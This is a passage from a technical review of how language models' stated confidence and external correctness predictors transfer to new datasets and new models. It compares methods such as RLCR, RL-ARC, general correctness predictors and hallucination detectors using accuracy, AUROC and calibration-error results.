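| Big-Math | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 52.5% | 0.55–0.57 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

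RLCR transferred better than the classifiers from both sources. On familiar maths problems the classifiers did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better partly because the model writes out its doubts before stating its confidence. When they left out that analysis at test time, ECE on the held-out datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the gain seems to come from the reward.

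The HotpotQA result also held for two other models. On the same six held-out datasets, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.59 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

The averages hide large calibration errors on individual datasets. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's answers were right 91% of the time, but its ECE was 0.30. The model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE of 0.09 there because its constant high confidence happened to suit an easy dataset. On SimpleQA, RLCR was right 12% of the time, with an ECE of 0.34. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RLCR's average confidence was at least 61% on CommonsenseQA and at most 46% on SimpleQA. RLCR adjusted its confidence to the dataset, but not by enough.

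A variant given a short round of supervised training before the maths run had an AUROC of 0.66 on the held-out datasets, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to a question outside maths and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% and lowered AUROC to 0.62, so some of the higher AUROC may have come from errors that were easy to spot. Damani and colleagues think more diverse training data would reduce this problem, but did not test this.

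### Transfer from maths to obscure facts

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on SimpleQA. The last row of the table uses the critic, a network that learns to predict the reward while the main model trains. Of their methods, this is the closest to a separate classifier. ECE here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
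|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Reward for stated confidence | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |

AUROC clearly improved, even though the model could answer almost none of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues point out that the calibration error is similar to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.45. This is a low standard, since the Brier score of 0.34 is worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. They also conclude that the critic generalized less well, which is true of its calibration, but its AUROC was slightly higher, and recalibration could correct its overconfidence.

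### RL-ARC

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model report its confidence in its reasoning (r) and in its answer (q). It subtracts 0.4(q − r)² from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and 0.15r² when it is wrong. The aim is to discourage high confidence in an answer when the model doubts its reasoning.

With the two extra terms, reporting the true probability no longer quite maximizes the expected reward. When the true probability is 0.5, the best confidence to report is about 0.47. This downward bias is small, but it slightly lowers ECE wherever a model would otherwise be overconfident.

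Lee and Lee trained on Big-Math and tested on StrategyQA, GPQA, HotpotQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They trained their separate classifier on answers to maths problems from the model trained for correctness.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-8B accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
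| Correctness reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 47.6% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The classifier again did well in its training domain and badly outside it. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.72 on maths and 0.51 on the held-out datasets. RL-ARC had the lowest ECE for both models, but its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.01 higher than before training. For a Llama model that had already learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.19, AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.64 and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 43.3%.

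Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math with the RLCR reward, but AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.67 in the original and 0.56 here. The setups differed in details such as the number of problems and the number of responses per problem. The 0.11 gap in AUROC makes small leads in either table hard to interpret.

### Better ranking or lower confidence

Lee and Lee tested whether RL-ARC's lower ECE reflected more than a general drop in confidence. They randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidence scores among its answers, which kept the distribution of scores but broke their connection to particular answers. On the held-out datasets, ECE was 0.50 with the correctness reward, 0.19 with the shuffled scores and 0.16 with the real ones. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence alone.

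RL-ARC's average Brier score for Qwen2.5-7B supports the same reading. At 0.26, it is no better than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model scored better, at 0.21. But always stating the model's rate of correct answers on each held-out dataset would have scored about 0.17, so even this model needed recalibration.

Training on HotpotQA improved ranking more than training on maths did. On the four held-out datasets used to test both of Damani and colleagues' RLCR models, AUROC averaged 0.65 for the model trained on HotpotQA and 0.60 for the one trained on maths. Removing paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions may have helped by giving the model many questions on which it had good reason to doubt its answers. HotpotQA is also more similar than maths to most of these test sets.

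The correctness-trained model's stated confidence is a weak baseline for ranking answers, because it is nearly the same for every answer. The average probability of the model's answer tokens is a fairer baseline. It ranked answers better than the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model did on GSM8K (0.78 against 0.74), MATH-500 (0.79 against 0.72) and HotpotQA itself (0.72 against 0.69). The RLCR model ranked them better on the other four datasets, including TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.50).

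Longer training may make ranking worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that RLCR and two similar methods improved ECE and the Brier score over training, while AUROC, which measures ranking, fell. The models tried only a few different confidence values per question, which left few alternatives to compare by reward. Supervised training beforehand doubled the number of values and improved all three measures. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence values cluster on a few numbers that right and wrong answers share.

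Developers can check for overconfidence on a new domain without labels. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in its different answers should sum to at most 1. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the correctness-trained model's sums did.

### Choosing between a reward and a classifier

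The evidence favors calibration rewards over separate classifiers when both are trained on one dataset and tested on another. However, training on a single dataset gave those classifiers little variety to learn from. Pooling datasets improved probes in the 49-dataset study, but no one appears to have compared RLCR with a classifier trained on pooled data.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives a classifier more varied data in another way, by training a separate calibrator on answers the main model gave at different stages of its training. After training on maths, this calibrator outperformed one trained only after the main model's training ended, and its lead widened on factual questions, possibly because of the broader data. It also improved the confidence estimates of models trained with other calibration rewards, though less consistently for later versions of RLCR models.

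Reinforcement learning also usually changes the target model's answers, so the builder has to grade the new ones and check that accuracy hasn't dropped. The builder can avoid this by applying the reward only to the part of the response after the answer. When Damani and colleagues did this with a model trained for correctness, it kept its accuracy on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was 0.53 there and 0.57 on the held-out datasets, no better than the classifiers.

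### The number of training domains

No published study appears to have varied the number of domains in calibration training while holding compute fixed. Damani et al. and Lee and Lee both used HotpotQA and maths, but neither mixed the two. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained a separate model on each of three question-answering datasets and tested each model on all three, so it also measures transfer only from single datasets.

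The closest result on mixing training domains is about accuracy rather than calibration. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), training on an even mixture of domains gave higher accuracy on every target domain than training on any single domain. The mixture apparently included the test domains, so this result doesn't show how well a model trained this way would do on a new domain.

To test this, the builder can hold out maths and repeat the five-run comparison proposed for fine-tuning (four single sources and one even mixture) with the RLCR reward. With 8,000 questions per run and 32 responses per question, as in Damani and colleagues' runs, each run generates 256,000 responses, and all five generate about 1.3 million. If maths is instead one of the training sources, the builder should equalise compute by matching the number of generated tokens rather than questions, because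 maths responses are longer. Damani and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for maths and 1,536 for HotpotQA.

Results for each run should include AUROC, ECE and the ECE of shuffled scores on GSM8K and MATH, with the same metrics for a classifier trained on the same mixture. If training on the mixture lowers ECE on the held-out datasets but does not change AUROC, recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers would probably work as well with far less compute.

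## Training one predictor on the answers of many language models

The experiments so far varied the training data by adding questions. A builder can also put the same questions to several language models, grade all the answers, and train one predictor on them. This usually takes less work than adding a dataset, because the reference answers and the grading rule already exist. It could also save work later, because a predictor that works for any model doesn't need retraining when a company replaces its target model.

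### One general predictor against eight specialized ones

In its main experiment, *Generalized Correctness Models* tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on exam questions from MMLU. The models answered in free text, and a language model with access to the answer key graded the responses. This gave about 10,000 training answers and 3,500 test answers per model. All eight models received the same questions, and the researchers excluded every model's answers to the test questions from the training data.

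The predictor was Qwen3-8B with low-rank adapters. The researchers gave it the target model's name, the question and the response, and asked whether the response was correct. The score was the predictor's probability of "yes". They trained one general predictor on all eight sets of answers, and eight specialized predictors on one set each. They then repeated the experiment with TriviaQA. The table gives averages over the eight target models.

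| Dataset | Accuracy, specialized | Accuracy, general | AUROC, specialized | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7% | 82.9% | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | 84.4% | 86.5% | 0.869 | 0.901 |

On MMLU, the general predictor beat the specialized predictors by 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. Its AUROC was higher for every target model on both datasets, while average ECE was between 0.02 and 0.03 for both kinds of predictor. A third version, trained on six models' attempts to turn questions into database queries, beat specialized predictors by 0.053 AUROC for one model and 0.028 for another. In a triage test that allowed 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, the general predictor had 10.8% more coverage than a specialized one.

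The researchers trained the general predictor on about 80,000 answers, the same total as the eight specialized predictors combined. For any one target model, the general predictor therefore had the same 10,000 answers as the specialized predictor plus 70,000 from other models, and it took eight times as many training steps. The comparison is fair for someone who needs predictors for all eight models, but it doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference for a single target.

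For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also trained both kinds of predictor until their validation loss began to rise. AUROC was then 0.912 for the general predictor and 0.894 for the specialized one, so the lead shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. With longer training, the specialized predictor slightly outperformed the general predictor from the main experiment (0.890). Nearly half of the original lead therefore seems to come from the number of training steps. The rest may come from the variety of models or just from having more graded answers. Sampling eight answers per question from Llama alone would separate these two explanations, because both predictors would then train on 80,000 answers to the same questions.

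### Two unseen models

The general predictor also worked on models whose answers it had not trained on. The table gives AUROC on MMLU.

| Target model | Its own P(True) | Specialized predictor | General predictor, no training on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The predictor also stayed well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B. The Phi result is the stronger evidence because the eight training models included five Qwen models and no Phi models. Both tests used MMLU questions, so only the target model was new.

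### From exam questions to trivia

The researchers tested the MMLU-trained general predictor on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, and the new dataset caused a different kind of loss in performance.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 82.7% | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Specialized, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| General, trained on TriviaQA | 84.7% | 0.905 | 0.029 |
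| General, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| General, trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The MMLU predictor ranked trivia answers as well as a specialized predictor trained on trivia, and only 0.009 worse than the general predictor trained on trivia, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of the calibration error. This also raised accuracy by 1.6 points, so some of the predictor's mistakes came from a misplaced threshold. If a different base rate explains most of the miscalibration, the base-rate correction might achieve a similar improvement with about 100 labels.

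*Generalized Correctness Models* concludes that correctness prediction transfers better across model families than across datasets. That is true of calibration, but the predictor's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones held up in both cases. The evidence on datasets is also thin, because it covers only one target model and one transfer, from MMLU to TriviaQA, which both contain mostly factual questions. The researchers didn't use TriviaQA to test a predictor trained on only one model's MMLU answers, so it is unclear whether training on eight models' answers helped with the new dataset.

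They trained a joint predictor on both datasets. For the two target models they report, its AUROC was 0.005 to 0.011 higher than that of general predictors trained on one dataset, but ECE for Llama's trivia answers rose from 0.029 to 0.046. The joint predictor also had twice as much training data and had trained on both of the datasets used to test it.

Recalibration is less useful on familiar data. The researchers tried seven methods on the TriviaQA predictors, which were already well calibrated. The best two, temperature scaling and a smooth curve called a spline, lowered ECE by less than 0.003 on average, while Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, raised it by 0.013. The number of answers per training step affected calibration far more. For one specialized predictor, ECE was 0.025 with 16 answers per step, 0.146 with one and 0.102 with 128. A builder should check this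 setting before attributing poor calibration to a new domain.

### What the other models' answers add

To find out what the predictors rely on, the researchers retrained them with parts of the input removed. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| Input | Specialized | General | Lead of the general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.046 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.042 |
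| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.033 |

Each addition helps both predictors. The answer letter lets a predictor compare the answer with what it has learned about the subject, and the full response adds reasoning and phrasing. But the general predictor's lead is largest when the input contains no answer. Training on other models' results must therefore give it information about the questions themselves, probably about which kinds language models tend to get wrong.

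The researchers put more weight on subject knowledge. They point out that the answer letter raised the general predictor's accuracy by about 7 points and the specialized predictor's by only 4. The gains in AUROC were similar, at 0.071 for the general predictor and 0.075 for the specialized one.

The name of the target model mattered little. The researchers removed it from the version with answer letters, since the style of a full response could reveal which model wrote it. AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the specialized predictor's 0.810, though accuracy fell by 2.6 points. This is consistent with the good results on unseen models. But if a predictor receives only the question, the name is its only information about the target. For an unfamiliar name, it can do little more than estimate how hard the question is for language models in general.

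### Private information about a model's own correctness

If a model's activations held information about its own correctness that no other model could supply, the best predictor would be built from the target model itself. Researchers disagree about whether such information exists. Kadavath and colleagues found a small amount of it in P(IK). Kapoor and colleagues dispute its importance because their fine-tuned predictors also worked on other models' answers, and predictors that used text embeddings performed as well as their probe.

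*Generalized Correctness Models* tested the idea by making predictors from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B and training each to predict both models' correctness on MMLU. The two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. The table gives the predictors' AUROC.

| Target model | Predictor made from | Question only | With the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
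| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the response included, Qwen predicted correctness more accurately for both models, and its lead was larger on Llama's answers than on its own. Qwen also answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%), so it probably recognizes more wrong answers. This effect was large in a similar test within the Gemma 3 family, where a predictor made from the 4-billion-parameter model judged that model's own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while one made from the 27-billion-parameter model reached 83.1%.

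The question-only results are a better test of private information, because knowing the right answer helps less when there is no response to check. In the paper's headline comparison, predictors made from Llama and Qwen forecast Llama's correctness with 77.6% and 78.2% accuracy, respectively. Always predicting "correct" would score 78.3%, so this comparison can't detect private information. On AUROC, which is more informative, the Qwen predictor beats the Llama predictor by 0.031 when the target is Qwen and by 0.006 when it is Llama. This difference is consistent with a small advantage in self-prediction, but with about 3,500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.01.

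In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like these can hide private information. Pairs of models in their study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of maths questions, so a signal of one model's success also predicts the other's. They therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

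They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and later added Qwen3-32B. For each target model, they trained question-only probes on its own activations and on those of the other models. They trained on all the questions and restricted only the test set to disagreements. Training on disagreements alone would have let a probe succeed by predicting the other model's result and reversing it. The next table compares each target's own probe with the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

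| Dataset | Difference in AUROC, all questions | Difference in AUROC, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.010 to +0.018 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
| HotpotQA without passages | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.025 |
| Mintaka (factual questions) | −0.014 to +0.017 | 0.000 to +0.032 |

On disagreements, the target's own activations gave a statistically significant advantage for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it reflects whether a model has retrieved a particular fact. In maths, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage, even on disagreements.

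These results make a good case that some private information exists for factual recall, but the amounts are tiny. The published differences and percentages imply that the targets' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA disagreements, where guessing would give 0.5. The test also penalizes the other models' probes. If a probe on Llama's activations detects whether Llama will succeed, that signal is wrong for Gemma on every question where the two models disagree. The gap in AUROC therefore includes this penalty as well as any benefit from Gemma's own activations. The gap is still evidence of something specific to each model, because neither probe should have had a consistent advantage if activations held only public information about the question.

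The results on all questions matter more to someone building a predictor, because identifying these disagreements requires knowing the correct answers. Across all questions in the factual datasets, using the target model's own activations instead of the best alternative changed AUROC by at most about 0.02. The strength of the predictor's underlying model made a bigger difference in the swapping experiment, at least when the predictor could read the response.

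### Text embeddings as a baseline

A text-embedding model turns a question into a list of numbers without any access to the target model. Ashuach and colleagues trained correctness probes on the output of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model and compared them with the same kind of probe trained on the target's own activations. The probes trained on the target's activations were only slightly better on factual questions and no better in maths.

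Another of their experiments suggests why. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, and trained probes on the target model's activations for this stripped text. The probes kept 75% of their original lead over guessing on TriviaQA and 54% on Mintaka. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore comes from which people, places and topics a question mentions. On GSM1K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the probes trained on stripped text did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.49.

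An embedding classifier takes little compute, and it works as a first predictor for a closed model and a good baseline for predictors that need more compute. It's risky in a new domain, because the names and topics it has learned may not appear there. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained embedding classifiers on trivia, and these did no better than chance on simple sums.

### Reading another model's text or its activations

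Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether a probe can work for a new model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that it can. They trained probes with low-rank adapters on five models to flag invented names, dates and citations in long texts. When they tested a probe on text by another model, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for the probe's own model. In *CHORD*, by contrast, four ordinary detectors trained on two model families and tested on a third had average AUROCs of 0.498 to 0.518, close to chance.

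The difference is which model processes the text. Obeso and colleagues passed each text through the model on which they had trained the probe, so the probe always received the kind of activations it was trained on. In *CHORD*, the detectors received the activations of the new target model. Each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, so the 17th number in a Llama activation has no particular connection with the 17th number in a Qwen activation. The detectors fell to near chance even in a pilot study with three models whose activations were lists of the same length.

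A probe trained on one model can lose almost all its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers when applied to another, even if both models represent correctness equally well. Suppose the second model's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's. With 4,096 activations, a probe direction from the first model will typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with the right direction in the second. Suppose also that the activations vary equally in all directions, and that the right direction separates correct and incorrect answers by 1.5 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.86. The transferred probe then separates them by about 0.02 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.51.

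*CHORD*'s own detector had an average AUROC of 0.804 on unseen model families. It divides the activations into blocks and gives a neural network the distances and similarities between blocks from different tokens and layers. These depend less on a model's particular coordinates than the raw activations do. Training also holds out one source model at a time and favors updates that improve detection on that model.

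That last step is a domain-generalization method that treats each model as a domain. Replacing it with ordinary pooled training lowered AUROC by 0.077, to 0.727, only slightly above the 0.715 of the best method that needs no training. This difference is much larger than the average gains in DomainBed, which suggests that specialized training methods are worth reconsidering when the domains are different models' activations.

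The approach Obeso and colleagues tested is simpler for most builders. It requires running a second model over each text, but it works even if the target model's vendor hides its activations. A large monitoring model is better if the budget allows, because probes on larger models did better on every model's text. Text written by larger models was also harder to check. The labels Obeso and colleagues used mark invented details rather than wrong answers, so a builder should confirm the result on graded answers.

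The graded text can also come from a different model than the one being probed. A probe on a Mistral model did about equally well whether it was trained on labelled texts from Llama or from Mistral itself, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.02.

### A new model and a new dataset together

In practice, a target model and its questions may change at the same time. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) tested a detector called GURI under this condition. GURI uses the ten most probable tokens at every step and their probabilities, which some companies provide with each answer. An earlier detector, LOS-Net, uses only the probabilities, so it can't distinguish an answer in which the main alternatives were "big" and "small" from one in which they were "big" and "huge", although the first is more likely to contain an error. GURI adds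 a fixed random code for each token's text, which is the same for every target model.

Each detector was trained on one model's answers to one dataset. The next table averages the AUROC scores for three models on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Plain confidence is a summary of the target model's token probabilities, such as their average.

| What is new at test time | Plain confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
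| Only the questions | 0.623 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| The target model | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.698 |
| The dataset | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| The target model and the dataset | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |

GURI's AUROC falls by 0.124 with a new model, 0.089 with a new dataset and 0.201 with both, so the combined loss is almost the sum of the separate losses. GURI still beats LOS-Net by 0.049 in the last row, but it no longer beats plain confidence, which needs almost no training. Transfer to or from Natural Questions with passages was worse. Even with the same target model, GURI's AUROC was 0.529, compared with 0.591 for plain confidence.

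These labels are rough because the three models had to keep writing until they reached 100 tokens, even after finishing their answers, and the grader accepted an answer if the reference appeared anywhere in the text. Goldshtein and colleagues also trained each detector on only one model and one dataset, and did not test whether pooling data from several models and datasets would reduce the combined loss.

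*CHORD* tested transfer to a new model and transfer to a new benchmark only separately, and it warns against treating the results as evidence of transfer to both at once. On a new benchmark with the same target model, the ordinary detectors recovered to between 0.637 and 0.680, and the *CHORD* detector reached 0.780.

### More models or more datasets

If the questions will stay much the same but the target model may change, a builder should grade answers from more models. The evidence for this is strongest when the predictor is a judge that reads both the question and the response. A company that answers exam-style questions and changes models twice a year could train such a judge on answers from several model families and probably keep it through the next change. Checking the judge on about 100 graded answers from each new model would be sensible, because the grader may also treat an unfamiliar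 writing style differently.

Other models' answers can also help when the target model makes few mistakes, because weaker models supply more wrong answers for training. These answers should stay out of the test set, since a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to recognize.

If the kinds of question will change, adding datasets is a better choice than adding models. Pooling datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks in the 49-dataset study, whereas no experiment has shown that adding models improves transfer to a new dataset. A builder who can't add another dataset should at least set aside a few hundred graded answers from the new domain for recalibration, which reversed most of the decline in the move from MMLU to TriviaQA.

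Someone building a probe should run all the models' texts through one monitoring model instead of mixing activations from different models. For a detector based on token probabilities, both kinds of variety are worth trying, and the detector should still be compared with plain confidence.

Developers who can't train a predictor can instead put graded answers in the prompt. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, showing Qwen3-32B the five most similar graded answers from Gemma 3 27B raised the AUROC of its confidence in Gemma's responses from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. The method took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained predictor.

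The six-dataset plan can compare the two kinds of variety directly. With mathematics held out, every predictor trains on 8,000 graded answers, each to a different question.

| | Target model's answers only | Answers from four models |
|---|---|---|
| One source dataset | 8,000 from one model | 2,000 from each model |
| Four source datasets | 2,000 from each dataset | 500 from each combination |

There are ten runs in total if the top row is repeated for each of the four source datasets. The builder then tests every predictor on GSM8K and MATH, using answers from the target model and from a model not used in training. If training on four datasets raises AUROC on the target model's maths answers but training on four models doesn't, the builder should grade answers from a new dataset next. If training on four models helps only with the unseen model's answers, the extra models are worth including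 only when the target model is likely to change.
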